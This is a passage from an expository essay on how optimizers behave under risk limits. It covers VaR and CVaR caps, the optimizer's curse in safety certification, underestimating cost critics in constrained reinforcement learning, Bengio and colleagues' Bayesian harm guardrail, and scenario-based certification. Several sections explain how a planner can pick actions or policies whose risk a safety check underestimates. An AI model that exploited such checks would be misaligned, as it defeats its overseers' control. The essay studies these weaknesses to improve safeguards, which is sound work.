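Insuring the intermediate states uses money that the investor would otherwise have spread over all the states. The capped investor therefore has about 11% less than the uncapped one in good states and in the worst ones, so large losses are larger under the cap. Basak and Shapiro prove, for a standard family of utility functions and state prices, that expected losses in the extreme region are at least as large with a cap as without one.

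In the tabulated cases, though, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger than the uncapped investor's. The cap also does much of what a regulator would want. In the example above, it cuts the probability of ending below $90 from about 28% to 1%. It also cuts the average shortfall below $90 from about $5 to about 50 cents, counting outcomes with no shortfall as zero. But the remaining losses are the ones most likely to bankrupt the investor and spread to creditors.

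The cap also changes how the investor trades before the deadline. At the upper threshold, final wealth drops from $90 to about $40. An investor close to that threshold buys more stock than an uncapped investor would, hoping to finish at the floor, and accepts a much larger loss if the bet fails. The fishery controller described earlier behaved similarly when its fish stock was in trouble.

When many investors do this, they can affect the whole market. Basak and Shapiro model an economy with one capped and one uncapped investor, both with logarithmic utility. Stock prices are more volatile in a down market than they would be in an uncapped economy, and less volatile in an up market. They suggest that this might help explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they don't test this on data.

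### Limiting the expected loss instead

Basak and Shapiro's alternative is to limit the average size of the shortfall, valued at state prices:

E[ξ × max(F − W, 0)] ≤ L

Under the probability cap, raising wealth from $36 to $60 in a bad state doesn't help the investor comply, because $60 is still below the floor. Under the expected-loss limit, every dollar of shortfall counts toward the limit. The investor still accepts losses in the worst states, where insurance costs most, but partly insures against them and ends with more wealth in those states than an investor with no limit. Wealth no longer drops suddenly at a threshold, so the incentive to gamble disappears. The investor never holds a larger share of wealth in stock than they would without the limit.

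In many realistic cases, losses in the worst states were two to ten times as large under the probability cap as under the expected-loss limit. This ratio depends heavily on how tight the limit is. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and α = 5%, it was 3.4 with an expected-loss limit of 0.5% of starting wealth and 1.3 with a limit of 2%. Since the cap makes these losses at most 10% larger than they would be with no rule, most of the difference arises because the expected-loss limit reduces them.

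### Jumps, spending and repeated checks

Later models changed the market, the investor or the timing of the cap. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) added jumps, which are sudden price changes that leave no time to trade. Investors demand extra return for bearing this risk, and the paper finds that this premium pushes the capped investor towards full insurance. It also finds that, halfway through the year, the capped investor is better off than an uncapped one in more of the bad states.

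But the same three regions remain, and the worst states, up to a probability of α, are still uninsured. Final losses also get worse, judging by the numbers in their working paper. Without a jump premium, the capped investor ends with about 89% of the uncapped investor's wealth in an uninsured state. When the market prices in twice the true frequency of jumps, the figure is about 75%. The improvement halfway through the year therefore doesn't last until the date the cap applies.

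Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002), in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, modeled a market in which investors spend money along the way and half of them face a cap. The cap usually made the market calmer and severe falls less likely. But extreme falls became more likely than with no cap when the cap was loose (α = 5%), the floor was very high (99% of starting wealth) or investors spent a large share of their wealth. A cap can therefore stabilize a market even though each capped investor, as in the original model, leaves the worst states uninsured and concentrates losses there.

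The strongest disagreement comes from Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*. They argue that firms recalculate a limit continually as the portfolio changes, rather than setting it once and waiting a year. They find that a trader under such a limit always takes less risk than an unconstrained trader and is less likely to suffer extreme losses. They also show that any limit on the average loss in the tail has an equivalent VaR limit.

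This is probably because a portfolio's return over a very short period is close to normally distributed if prices move smoothly. In a normal distribution, the loss exceeded with 1% probability is 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, and the average of the worst 1% of losses is 2.67. Limiting either one in effect limits the standard deviation, so the trader can't reduce one by increasing the other.

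The benefit of repeating a limit may depend on how often it is repeated. Basak and Shapiro mention that repeating the limit doesn't change the structure of their solution, but they don't publish the details. The thesis *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits* finds that adding a check at an intermediate date restrains extreme risk-taking better than a single limit does, and that expected-loss limits still do better than VaR limits.

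For a chemical plant, continual checks would change little, because an explosion happens all at once. If the regulator replaced the yearly 1% cap with a daily cap of 1/365 of a percent, and the danger were the same every day, the plant could leave C unguarded and meet the daily cap as well as the yearly one. Frequent checks do restrain an optimizer whose losses build up gradually, because it has to cut its exposure as those losses grow.

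### Rare severe costs and frequent mild ones

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually limit the expected total cost rather than the probability of harm. This limit doesn't favour severe harms, but it treats rare severe harms the same as frequent mild ones if their expected cost is equal. For example, an agent that incurs a cost of 10 in every run has the same expected cost as one that incurs 1,000 in 1% of runs and nothing in the rest.

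Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker's *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes a metric that distinguishes some of these cases during training. The metric divides the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each run by the run's length, takes the highest value in each batch of runs, and averages the worst batches over a third of the training period. In the paper's illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but one has eight unsafe steps in a row and the other at most three.

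The tests of the metric used simple simulated tasks in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. For the hardest version, the table compares constrained policy optimization, which limits the average cost across all runs, with WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst half of runs.

| Measure | Constrained policy optimization | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training steps that were unsafe | 11% | 11% |
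| Consecutive-cost score, last third of training | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average cost after training (limit 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 |

The two agents spent the same share of training in the forbidden area, but WCSAC spent it in much longer stretches. Eckel and colleagues conclude that constrained policy optimization explored more safely, which matters if the agent trains in the real world. If it trains in simulation, WCSAC is clearly the safer choice, because its final policy hardly ever broke the rule, while the final policy from constrained policy optimization exceeded the cost limit. Both results are averages over only three random seeds.

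The metric measures how long a violation lasts, not how much harm it does. A fatal collision that lasts one step scores lower than a long stretch of slight speeding. To make an agent account for severity, a designer has to build it into the cost function, for instance by counting deaths instead of accidents.

### Limits that count severity

If the plant's limit is on expected deaths, the optimizer compares savings per expected death instead of per percentage point. It then gives up C's guard last rather than first, because that guard costs only $1 million per death averted.

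An expected-death limit still treats a tiny chance of a thousand deaths like a larger chance of a few. A regulator who particularly wants to avoid disasters can limit *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev found a convenient formula for it, which Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. For a loss X and a worst fraction a, it is

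CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / a }

The number c is a trial threshold. Raising it by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(X > c)/a from the second, so the best c is the loss that X exceeds with probability a, the VaR. The formula then adds the average excess over c among the worst fraction a of outcomes, which gives their average loss. If only part of an accident's probability falls within that fraction, only that part counts.

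Suppose the plant leaves A, B and D unguarded and a is 1%. With c = 0, the expression equals 0.065/0.01 = 6.5 deaths. With c = 2, only D exceeds the threshold, and the expression reaches its minimum, 2 + (0.01 × 3)/0.01 = 5 deaths. The minimum is 5 because the worst 1% of outcomes is all accident D, which kills five people.

The formula also makes CVaR easier to optimize than a probability. With a finite list of possible outcomes, where outcome k has probability pₖ and loss Xₖ, a CVaR cap of M becomes

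- ηₖ ≥ Xₖ − c and ηₖ ≥ 0, for every outcome k
- c + Σ pₖηₖ / a ≤ M

If the losses are linear in the decision, these constraints are linear too, and an ordinary linear-programming solver can handle them. A probability cap often makes the problem non-convex.

Here is what the plant does under a cap of five deaths on the worst-1% average:

| Rule | Left unguarded | Spending on guards | Probability of an accident | Worst-1% average | Expected deaths |
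|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% probability cap | C | $8 million | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| CVaR cap of 5 | A, B and D | $10 million | 2% | 5 | 0.065 |
| Both | D | $13 million | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |

The CVaR cap leads the plant to guard only C, as the earlier charge of $2 million per expected death did. The optimizer uses all the risk this cap permits too, since the average over the worst 1% of outcomes is exactly five, but the harms it leaves unguarded are much milder.

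A CVaR cap can permit many mild harms. Suppose the plant faced fifty more possible accidents like D, each with a 1% chance of killing five people. If it left them all unguarded too, it would have a 52% chance of an accident and about 2.6 expected deaths a year, yet the average over the worst 1% of outcomes would still be five deaths. A regulator who wants to limit frequency as well as severity therefore needs a second limit. The cap can also permit a small chance of disaster. If nothing else could go wrong, it would allow a 0.005% chance of a thousand deaths, since that also averages five over the worst 1%.

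Actual portfolios show the same difference between the two measures, though less dramatically. Sarykalin and colleagues describe a credit portfolio, simulated with 20,000 scenarios, in which minimizing VaR left the average of the worst 1% of losses about 16% higher than minimizing CVaR. In their own test on ten bonds, minimizing VaR instead of CVaR cut VaR by 77% and raised the average of the worst 1% of losses by 13%. Both optimizers were minimizing VaR rather than maximizing return under a cap on it, but they still reduced the measured risk by making the tail worse.

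People within a firm may disagree about which measure to use. A trader may prefer VaR because the firm bears the largest losses, and a trader who loses their job can find another. The owner, who has to cover those losses, has more reason to prefer CVaR.

### Estimating the tail

The drawback of CVaR is that it requires an estimate of how bad the worst outcomes are. VaR depends on where the tail begins, so an error about the largest losses may not affect it. CVaR averages over the whole tail, where data is scarcest. In a sample of 1,000 outcomes, the average of the worst 1% uses only ten. A disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in such a sample.

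In simulations by Yamai and Yoshiba, which Sarykalin and colleagues summarize, VaR and CVaR had similar estimation errors when losses were close to normal. When the portfolio had a small chance of very large losses, CVaR estimates were considerably less stable, though larger samples made them more accurate. Sarykalin and colleagues object that the comparison used the same percentile for both measures, even though the measures describe different parts of the distribution. In one credit example, the average of the worst 5% of losses (95% CVaR) equalled the loss that the portfolio exceeded 1% of the time (99% VaR), so a fair comparison would use those two.

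They nevertheless advise against relying on CVaR without a good model of the tail. When they rebalanced a portfolio of seven funds each month, VaR did well on later data, probably because extreme past returns were a poor guide to future ones. Ignoring an unreliable tail can be sensible for an investor who wants good average returns. It is much less sensible for a regulator whose main concern is disasters, because the number of people an accident would kill remains uncertain even when a probability cap leaves it out of the rule.

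The plant's CVaR certificate depends on the estimate that accident D would kill 5 people. If D could kill 500, the optimizer would still leave it unguarded, and the true worst-1% average would be 500 instead of 5. A regulator can reduce this danger by deliberately using a high estimate of the death toll. With an estimate of 50, the plant could no longer leave D unguarded all year under a CVaR cap of 5.

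## What happens when the harm probability is only an estimate?

So far the plant's operator has mostly known the true probability of each accident. A real operator has to estimate it, and an optimizer that compares many options by their estimates tends to pick one whose estimate is too favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

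If three options are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With thirty such options, the average disappointment is about 2. It is smaller if the options' true values differ, because the highest estimate then often belongs to the best option. According to a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, the disappointment averages 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original paper gave the first figure as only 0.22.

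Safety tests have the same problem. A policy above the risk limit can pass only if the test underestimates its risk, and the only policies below the limit that fail are those whose risk the test overestimates. Underestimates are therefore more common among the policies that pass than among all the policies tested.

Suppose the true probability of accident C, if unguarded, is 1.2%, and engineers are equally likely to estimate it at 0.9% or 1.5%. Under the 1% cap, a plant that can't mix policies leaves C unguarded if the estimate is 0.9%, so its true risk exceeds the cap. If the estimate is 1.5%, the plant buys C's guard and leaves D unguarded. The engineers' estimates are right on average, but a plant leaves C unguarded only when its engineers have underestimated the probability.

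### A hundred candidates

Suppose a developer has a hundred candidate policies, the limit is a 1% chance of harm per trial, and every candidate has a true harm probability of 2%. The developer tries each one 300 times and passes it if it causes at most three harms, or 1% of trials. Each candidate causes six harms on average but has about a 15% chance of causing three or fewer, so about 15 of the hundred pass, although none of them meets the limit. There is also an 81% chance that the candidate with the fewest harms causes at most one, giving it an estimated harm rate of 0.33% or less.

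The optimizer's tendency to choose policies near the risk limit makes this worse, because riskier policies usually earn more. Suppose instead that the candidates fall into five groups of twenty, with riskier groups earning more. The optimizer chooses the highest earner that passes the same test.

| True harm probability | Chance that a given candidate passes | Chance that the optimizer's choice comes from this group |
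|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 65% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 15% | 61.7% |
| 3% | 2% | 31.8% |
| 4% | 0.2% | 3.9% |

About 35 candidates pass, and only a tenth of them are over the limit, so a regulator who checked one at random would probably find nothing wrong. But the optimizer's choice is over the limit 97% of the time.

A stricter test can prevent this. To certify a single candidate at 1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs 299 trials without any harm, because a policy with a harm rate of 1% has just under a 5% chance of passing (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). If the developer tests a hundred candidates this way, all with rates barely above 1%, at least one will almost certainly pass. A *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% error equally among the candidates, which leaves 0.05% for each. Each candidate then needs 757 harm-free trials, and the confidence is still 95% whichever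 passing candidate the developer picks. The number of trials per candidate grows slowly with the number of candidates, and even a million candidates would need only 1,673 trials each.

The stricter test also rejects more safe policies. A policy with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without harm but only a 47% chance of completing 757. To have a 90% chance of passing the longer test, it would need a harm rate of about 0.014%. A demanding test can therefore leave most of the permitted risk unused, as long as the optimizer can't keep retrying until something passes.

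### Plans that fit their own samples

An optimizer that plans directly against a random sample chooses among far more than a hundred candidates. Luedtke and Ahmed (2007), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, tested this kind of planning on a shipping problem with 40 suppliers and 50 customers. The planner must set the shipments before demand is known, using only a random sample of possible demands. The shipments must, with at least 95% probability, meet every customer's demand.

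Luedtke and Ahmed wanted a true failure rate of at most 5%, so they tried stricter limits on the sample. In one set of runs, the plan could fail in at most 3.6% of the sampled cases. They then estimated each plan's true failure rate on 250,000 new samples. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Samples the planner saw | Failure rate, steady demand | Failure rate, variable demand |
|---|---|---|
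| 5,000 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 7,500 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 5.0% |

With 5,000 samples, the true failure rate was more than 1.5 times the planner's target rate. More samples narrowed the gap, because a plan can't fit the quirks of a large sample as closely.

In another set of runs, the plan had to succeed in all 1,000 samples, yet its true failure rate still averaged about 4.5%. A plan fixed in advance with that failure rate would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of succeeding in all of them. The optimizer routinely found such plans because it could adjust 2,000 shipment quantities until the plan worked in every sample. Theorems on sampled scenarios give sample sizes large enough to prevent this, but only under certain conditions.

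### Agents that underestimate cost

In reinforcement learning, the estimate often comes from a *critic*, a neural network that learns to predict the total cost that will follow an action. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that many violations during training happen because critics underestimate this cost.

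When the agent is over its cost limit, training shifts it towards the actions with the lowest predicted cost. In the simplest methods, the critic then updates its predictions as if the agent will choose those actions from now on. If Q(s′, a′) is the true future cost of action a′ in the next state s′, and e is an error that averages zero for each action, then

E[ min over a′ of ( Q(s′, a′) + e ) ] ≤ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

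This is the optimizer's curse with the sign reversed. If three actions have the same true cost and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest prediction is 0.85 too low on average. The error also accumulates, because each state's prediction depends on the predictions for later states. If every update understated the next state's cost by 0.1 and the discount factor were 0.99, the total error would grow to almost 10.

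Gao and colleagues compared critics' predictions with the actual costs over 1,000 episodes. The critics consistently underestimated the costs with both constrained policy optimization and the PID multiplier.

Their correction stores the unsafe states the agent recently visited. Training then adds an extra cost when the agent visits a similar state, and the cost grows with the similarity. The weight on this extra cost rises if the critic's predictions have been too low and falls if they have been too high. Gao and colleagues tested the correction on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and six random seeds. The critics' errors moved close to zero. On the running tasks the agents stayed within the limit throughout training, and on the navigation tasks they violated it less than agents without the correction, with similar or better rewards. Gao and colleagues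 present these results as learning curves and don't give an average reduction.

Part of the improvement could come from the extra cost acting as a safety margin, whether or not it makes the critic more accurate. But when Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the agents earned less reward, and they violated the limit more often with 5 than with 3. A margin alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The agent also has to visit unsafe states before it can store them, so the correction doesn't help when an accident must never happen even once. And the extra cost fades as training goes on, so in theory the agent can eventually settle at the limit again.

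These findings fit the earlier evidence that Lagrangian agents finish close to their limit. The multiplier in those experiments responds to measured costs, so it can eventually compensate for a critic that underestimates them. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Lagrangian methods are highly susceptible to errors in the cost estimate. If the multiplier also relies on the critic's predictions, an underestimate reduces the penalty too, and nothing in the training loop corrects the error.

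### Testing after the search

A developer can avoid the correction for a hundred candidates by choosing one first and then testing it on new trials. Because the new trials had no influence on the choice, 299 harmless ones are enough. A candidate with a 2% harm rate has a 0.24% chance of passing, however good its first results looked.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), by Philip Thomas and colleagues, describes Seldonian algorithms, which build this test into training. The algorithm sets aside part of its data and uses the rest to find a candidate that is predicted to pass. It then uses the data it set aside to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm. If the bound is over the limit, the algorithm returns no solution.

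That guarantee covers one attempt. Suppose the developer changes the policy after each failure and tests it on new trials, and every version has a true harm rate just above 1%. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so after 14 attempts at least one has probably passed. To prevent this, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first attempt and halve it for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first test then requires 368 harm-free trials, and each later test requires about 69 more than the one before.

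Reusing the same trials for every candidate requires fewer trials, but it is less safe the more the verifier reveals, so a verifier that will check many candidates should reveal as little as possible. If the verifier returns only "pass" or "fail" and the search stops at the first pass, its only feedback before stopping is that every earlier candidate failed. The order in which it tries candidates therefore doesn't depend on the trial results, and correcting for the number of attempts is enough. If the verifier reports an estimated harm rate, the search can use it to choose the next candidate. After ten reports with ten possible values each, it could have arrived at any of ten billion candidates. Correcting for all of them takes 2,590 harm-free trials, and after a thousand reports the correction takes about 229,000.

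*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles selection from a list of settings that the developer fixes in advance. It tests every setting on the list and corrects for the number of tests. With the stated confidence, all the settings that pass comply with the harm limit, so the optimizer can safely take the one that earns the most. The correction can be less strict than Bonferroni's. If the developer orders the settings beforehand from apparently safest to riskiest and stops testing at the first failure, each test can use the full 5% error allowance. An unsafe setting can then pass only if the first unsafe one on the list does, which has at most a 5% chance. But the guarantee doesn't extend to a setting that the optimizer adds after seeing the results.

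Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that they and a similar paper a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method moves each estimate towards its group's average, and moves noisier estimates further. Suppose harm rates in the group average 2%, and this prior carries as much weight as 100 trials. A candidate with three harms in 300 trials then gets an estimate of (2 + 3)/(100 + 300) = 1.25% instead of 1%, and fails. A candidate with one harm in 300 gets 0.75% and passes, though it still has about a 24% chance of being over the limit.

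If the assumptions about the group are correct, such an estimate stays right on average no matter how many candidates the optimizer compares. The adjustment also has to account for anything else that influences the choice. In the five groups above, a high earner is probably riskier than its test result suggests, so an adjusted estimate that ignores earnings would still be too low for the policy the optimizer picks. If the optimizer designs new candidates to do well on the test, it is no longer choosing from the group that the adjustment assumed.

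### A bound that the system checks before each action

An AI system that acts all year can't run 299 trials of each action before taking it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm before each action and rejects the action if the bound is above a threshold C.

The guardrail starts with a list of *theories*, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. It gives each theory a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, so after observations z₁, …, zₜ, the posterior probability of theory τ is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability τ assigned to those observations. Suppose three theories remain, and they give different probabilities that the next action causes harm.

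| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| 3 | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.435%. A guardrail that compared this average with a 1% threshold would accept the action, even though the real risk is 30% if theory 3 is true.

Bengio and colleagues' first bound uses the theory with the largest product, here theory 3, and rejects the action. Once the true theory has the highest posterior probability, the theory with the largest product must predict at least as much harm as the true theory, because its posterior probability is no higher. If the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the true theory will eventually have the highest posterior probability, but the proof doesn't establish when.

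The second bound doesn't require independent observations. The guardrail goes down the list from the most probable theory and keeps each one whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps theories 1 and 2, which gives a bound of 0.5%, and it allows the action. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and rejects the action.

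If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below about 0.00005. As long as the true theory remains, the bound holds for every action at every time. The guarantee is therefore no weaker if a planner examines a billion actions and takes the one that only just passes, because the list of remaining theories doesn't depend on which actions the planner considers. A test on sampled trials would need a correction for all billion actions.

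But C limits the risk of each action, so the total risk over T actions can reach about δ + TC. To keep a plant's total risk under 1% for a year of hourly actions, a designer could allow 0.5% for δ and divide the other 0.5% equally among the 8,760 actions, which makes C about one in 1.75 million.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The machine explodes and ends the game if a single payout is too high, so the levers that pay best are also the most dangerous. The agent chooses at random but favours levers with higher expected payouts, and it has 1,024 theories about what makes a lever pay. With a very small α, the second guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions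 at C = 0.1, since a 10% risk on each of a game's 25 actions gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

They also found that when the agent pulled levers at random, the second bound was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theory guarantees. But at large values of α, it was usually too low for levers with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and the good overall rate came from the safer levers. A planner that chooses levers for their reward would pull the dangerous ones more often, so the bound would fail more often than the overall rate suggests.

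Exact posteriors are easy to calculate for 1,024 theories, but a realistic system would need a neural network to approximate them. The network's errors would differ from action to action, and a planner that searches for profitable actions that pass the safety check would tend to find those whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit such loopholes. The guarantee also holds only if the true theory is among those considered, and more data may not reveal an error that all the theories share.

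In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that more computation will bring the estimates closer to the true posteriors, so that safety could improve as AI systems become more powerful. But the planner can also use more computation to search more actions. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest underestimate would be about 5 standard deviations among a million actions and about 7 among a trillion. The network's typical error would have to fall by about a third to keep the largest underestimate from growing between those two searches. A planner that learned where the network goes wrong could find large errors with far fewer attempts.

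## Can sampled scenarios certify a bound when the optimizer chooses which ones to violate?

Correcting for the number of candidates works when that number is finite, but a planner that can set ten valves to any position has infinitely many candidates. For a large class of such problems, the *scenario approach* gives a guarantee that depends on the number of decision variables instead. The guarantee holds even if the optimizer chooses some sampled scenarios to ignore. But it covers only how often harm occurs, and an optimizer gains most by ignoring the scenarios where ensuring safety would most worsen its objective.

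### A decision that is safe in every sample

A *scenario* is one sampled realization of the uncertain circumstances in which a policy will act, such as one simulated year of weather and equipment faults. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed drawing N scenarios at random and finding the cheapest decision that is safe in all of them:

minimize cost(x)  subject to  g(x, ξᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

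The problem has to be convex. Here, that means two things. If two decisions are safe in a scenario, every weighted average of them is safe in it too. The function being minimized is also never higher at a weighted average of two decisions than the same weighted average of its values at those decisions.

Most sampled scenarios don't affect the best decision. If a town builds its sea wall to withstand N sampled surges, only the highest surge determines the wall's height. A scenario whose removal would change the best decision is called a *support constraint*, or support scenario. A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints, and a problem that always has exactly d is *fully supported*.

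We can use this to find the average probability of harm. Suppose we draw N + 1 scenarios, set one aside at random, and optimize over the rest. The decision fails in the scenario set aside only if including that scenario would have changed the decision, meaning it is one of the d support scenarios among the N + 1. Each scenario is equally likely to be set aside, so the average probability of harm is d/(N + 1). With ten variables and 999 scenarios, that is exactly 1%, or at most 1% if the problem isn't fully supported.

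An average of 1% leaves a large chance of exceeding 1%. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found the whole distribution. If V is the decision's true probability of harm, then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

with equality for fully supported problems. The right-hand side is a binomial tail. It is the chance that a policy fixed in advance, with a harm probability of exactly ε, would cause harm in at most d − 1 of N trials. Optimizing over d variables therefore weakens the evidence as much as tolerating d − 1 failures in an ordinary test. With one variable, as for the sea wall, the formula becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ, so 299 surges certify a 1% limit with 95% confidence, just as 299 harm-free trials certify a single candidate.

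With ten variables and 999 scenarios, the chance that the true risk exceeds 1% is about 46%. Campi and Garatti calculate how many scenarios are needed for the true risk to have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding a given limit. The last column of the table below shows the average risk in a fully supported problem.

| Limit on the probability of harm | Scenarios needed for ten variables | Average true probability of harm |
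|---|---|---|
| 10% | 285 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 2,942 | 0.34% |
| 0.1% | 29,513 | 0.034% |

The theorem requires more samples when there are more variables to adjust. In Luedtke and Ahmed's shipping problem, the planner had 2,000 quantities to adjust and only 1,000 samples, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an average failure rate of at most 5% would take about 40,000 samples.

### What it costs to let the optimizer discard scenarios

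In the table, a decision that is safe in every scenario leaves about two-thirds of the permitted risk unused on average. An optimizer could use more of that risk to improve its objective, and Campi and Garatti (2010) show how in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*. The optimizer draws more scenarios than it needs, discards k of them, and finds the best decision that is safe in the rest.

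One example has a single variable and a 20% limit on risk. With 15 scenarios and no discards, the true risk averages 6%. With 552 scenarios and 93 discards, it averages 17%. The chance of exceeding the limit is about 3.5% in both cases.

The guarantee must allow for the optimizer's choice, because it picks the scenarios to discard after seeing them all. The proof starts with one particular set of k scenarios, chosen in advance. The best decision for the other N − k scenarios doesn't depend on these k, so if its true probability of harm is v, it fails in all k of them with probability vᵏ. Combining this with the 2008 theorem bounds the chance that the decision both violates this set and exceeds the limit. The optimizer could have picked any of the C(N, k) possible sets, so the proof adds up the bound over all of them. The result simplifies to

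P(V > ε) ≤ C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k + d − 1

Each discard counts as one more tolerated failure, and the factor in front pays for the freedom to choose. For ten variables and ten discards, the factor is C(19, 10) = 92,378. But the binomial tail shrinks exponentially as N grows, so the factor adds less to the sample than its size suggests. These are the numbers of scenarios needed for a 1% limit with ten variables and 99.999% confidence:

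| What the optimizer may discard | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,942 |
| Ten scenarios, without the factor | About 4,490 |
| Ten scenarios, by any rule | About 6,230 |

The middle row is achievable if the optimizer is restricted in which scenarios it can discard. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, prove that the factor disappears if the optimizer discards scenarios in batches, where each batch has as many scenarios as there are variables and includes all the current support scenarios.

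The 2010 theorem holds for any method of choosing which scenarios to discard, as long as the final decision violates all of them. It would hold even for an algorithm that knew the true risks and picked the riskiest decision. So sampled scenarios can certify a bound on the frequency of harm when the optimizer chooses which ones to violate.

With more scenarios, the optimizer can use more of the limit. In a larger example, Campi and Garatti fit a strip around a cubic curve so that the strip contains 2,000 data points, then repeatedly discard points to narrow it. "Harm" here means that a new point falls outside the strip.

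| Points discarded | Width of the strip | Certified limit on new points outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

At 90 discards, the strip misses 4.5% of the sampled points, and the certified limit is about twice that. As the sample grows, the share that the optimizer may discard approaches the limit. If the optimizer discards the best possible set, it can with high confidence do at least as well as the true optimum under a slightly stricter limit. This result doesn't measure how much money the difference is worth, and *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) lists the lack of explicit performance bounds as a gap in the method.

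An optimizer can also choose among several numbers of discards after seeing how much each would improve the result. Campi and Garatti allow for this by adding up the error probabilities. They give each of the ten strips an error probability of 1 in 10 billion, so the probability that any of the ten limits fails is at most 1 in a billion. Such high confidence requires fairly few extra scenarios. With ten variables, no discards and a 1% limit, it takes about 4,450 scenarios instead of 2,942.

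### The scenarios that the optimizer drops

The optimizer discards the points at the strip's edges, because discarding any other point wouldn't make the strip narrower. For the sea wall, it discards the highest surges. With 1,693 sampled surges, the town can ignore the ten highest and still certify a 1% limit with 95% confidence. The wall then averages about 2.5 metres above the mean surge, compared with about 2.9 metres for a wall that withstands all of 299 sampled surges. The lower wall saves nearly $400,000, and the theorem holds no matter how far the ignored surges would overtop it.

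Suppose the plant's optimizer simulates 10,000 years without guards. Accidents C and D each happen in about 100 of those years, and A and B in about 50 each. The optimizer may discard up to 120 years of its choice and must buy guards against every accident in the rest. C's guard is the most expensive, so to save the most money the optimizer discards the years with accident C, which kills a thousand people.

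The plant's on/off guards make the problem non-convex, so the theorem doesn't apply. But there are only sixteen choices, and correcting for all of them certifies that the plant's risk is below 1.6% with 99% confidence, whichever of these years the optimizer discards.

An optimizer may not need to discard any sampled scenarios to leave a bad case uncovered. Calafiore and Campi describe a problem in which x must be at least a million in one case in a million and at least zero in all others. The smallest x that covers every case is 1,000,000, but x can be zero if the bad case is ignored. A sample of 2,942 scenarios would miss the bad case 99.7% of the time, and the scenario program would then return zero with a valid certificate.

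Investors use discarding for the same purpose. *Risk-Return Trade-off with the Scenario Approach in Practice* (2012) develops two removal schemes for choosing a portfolio. The scenarios that limit a portfolio's guaranteed return are those with the heaviest losses. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* considers the size of a violation separately from its probability and derives an upper bound on the worst violation for sampled convex programs.

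### Counting support scenarios after the fact

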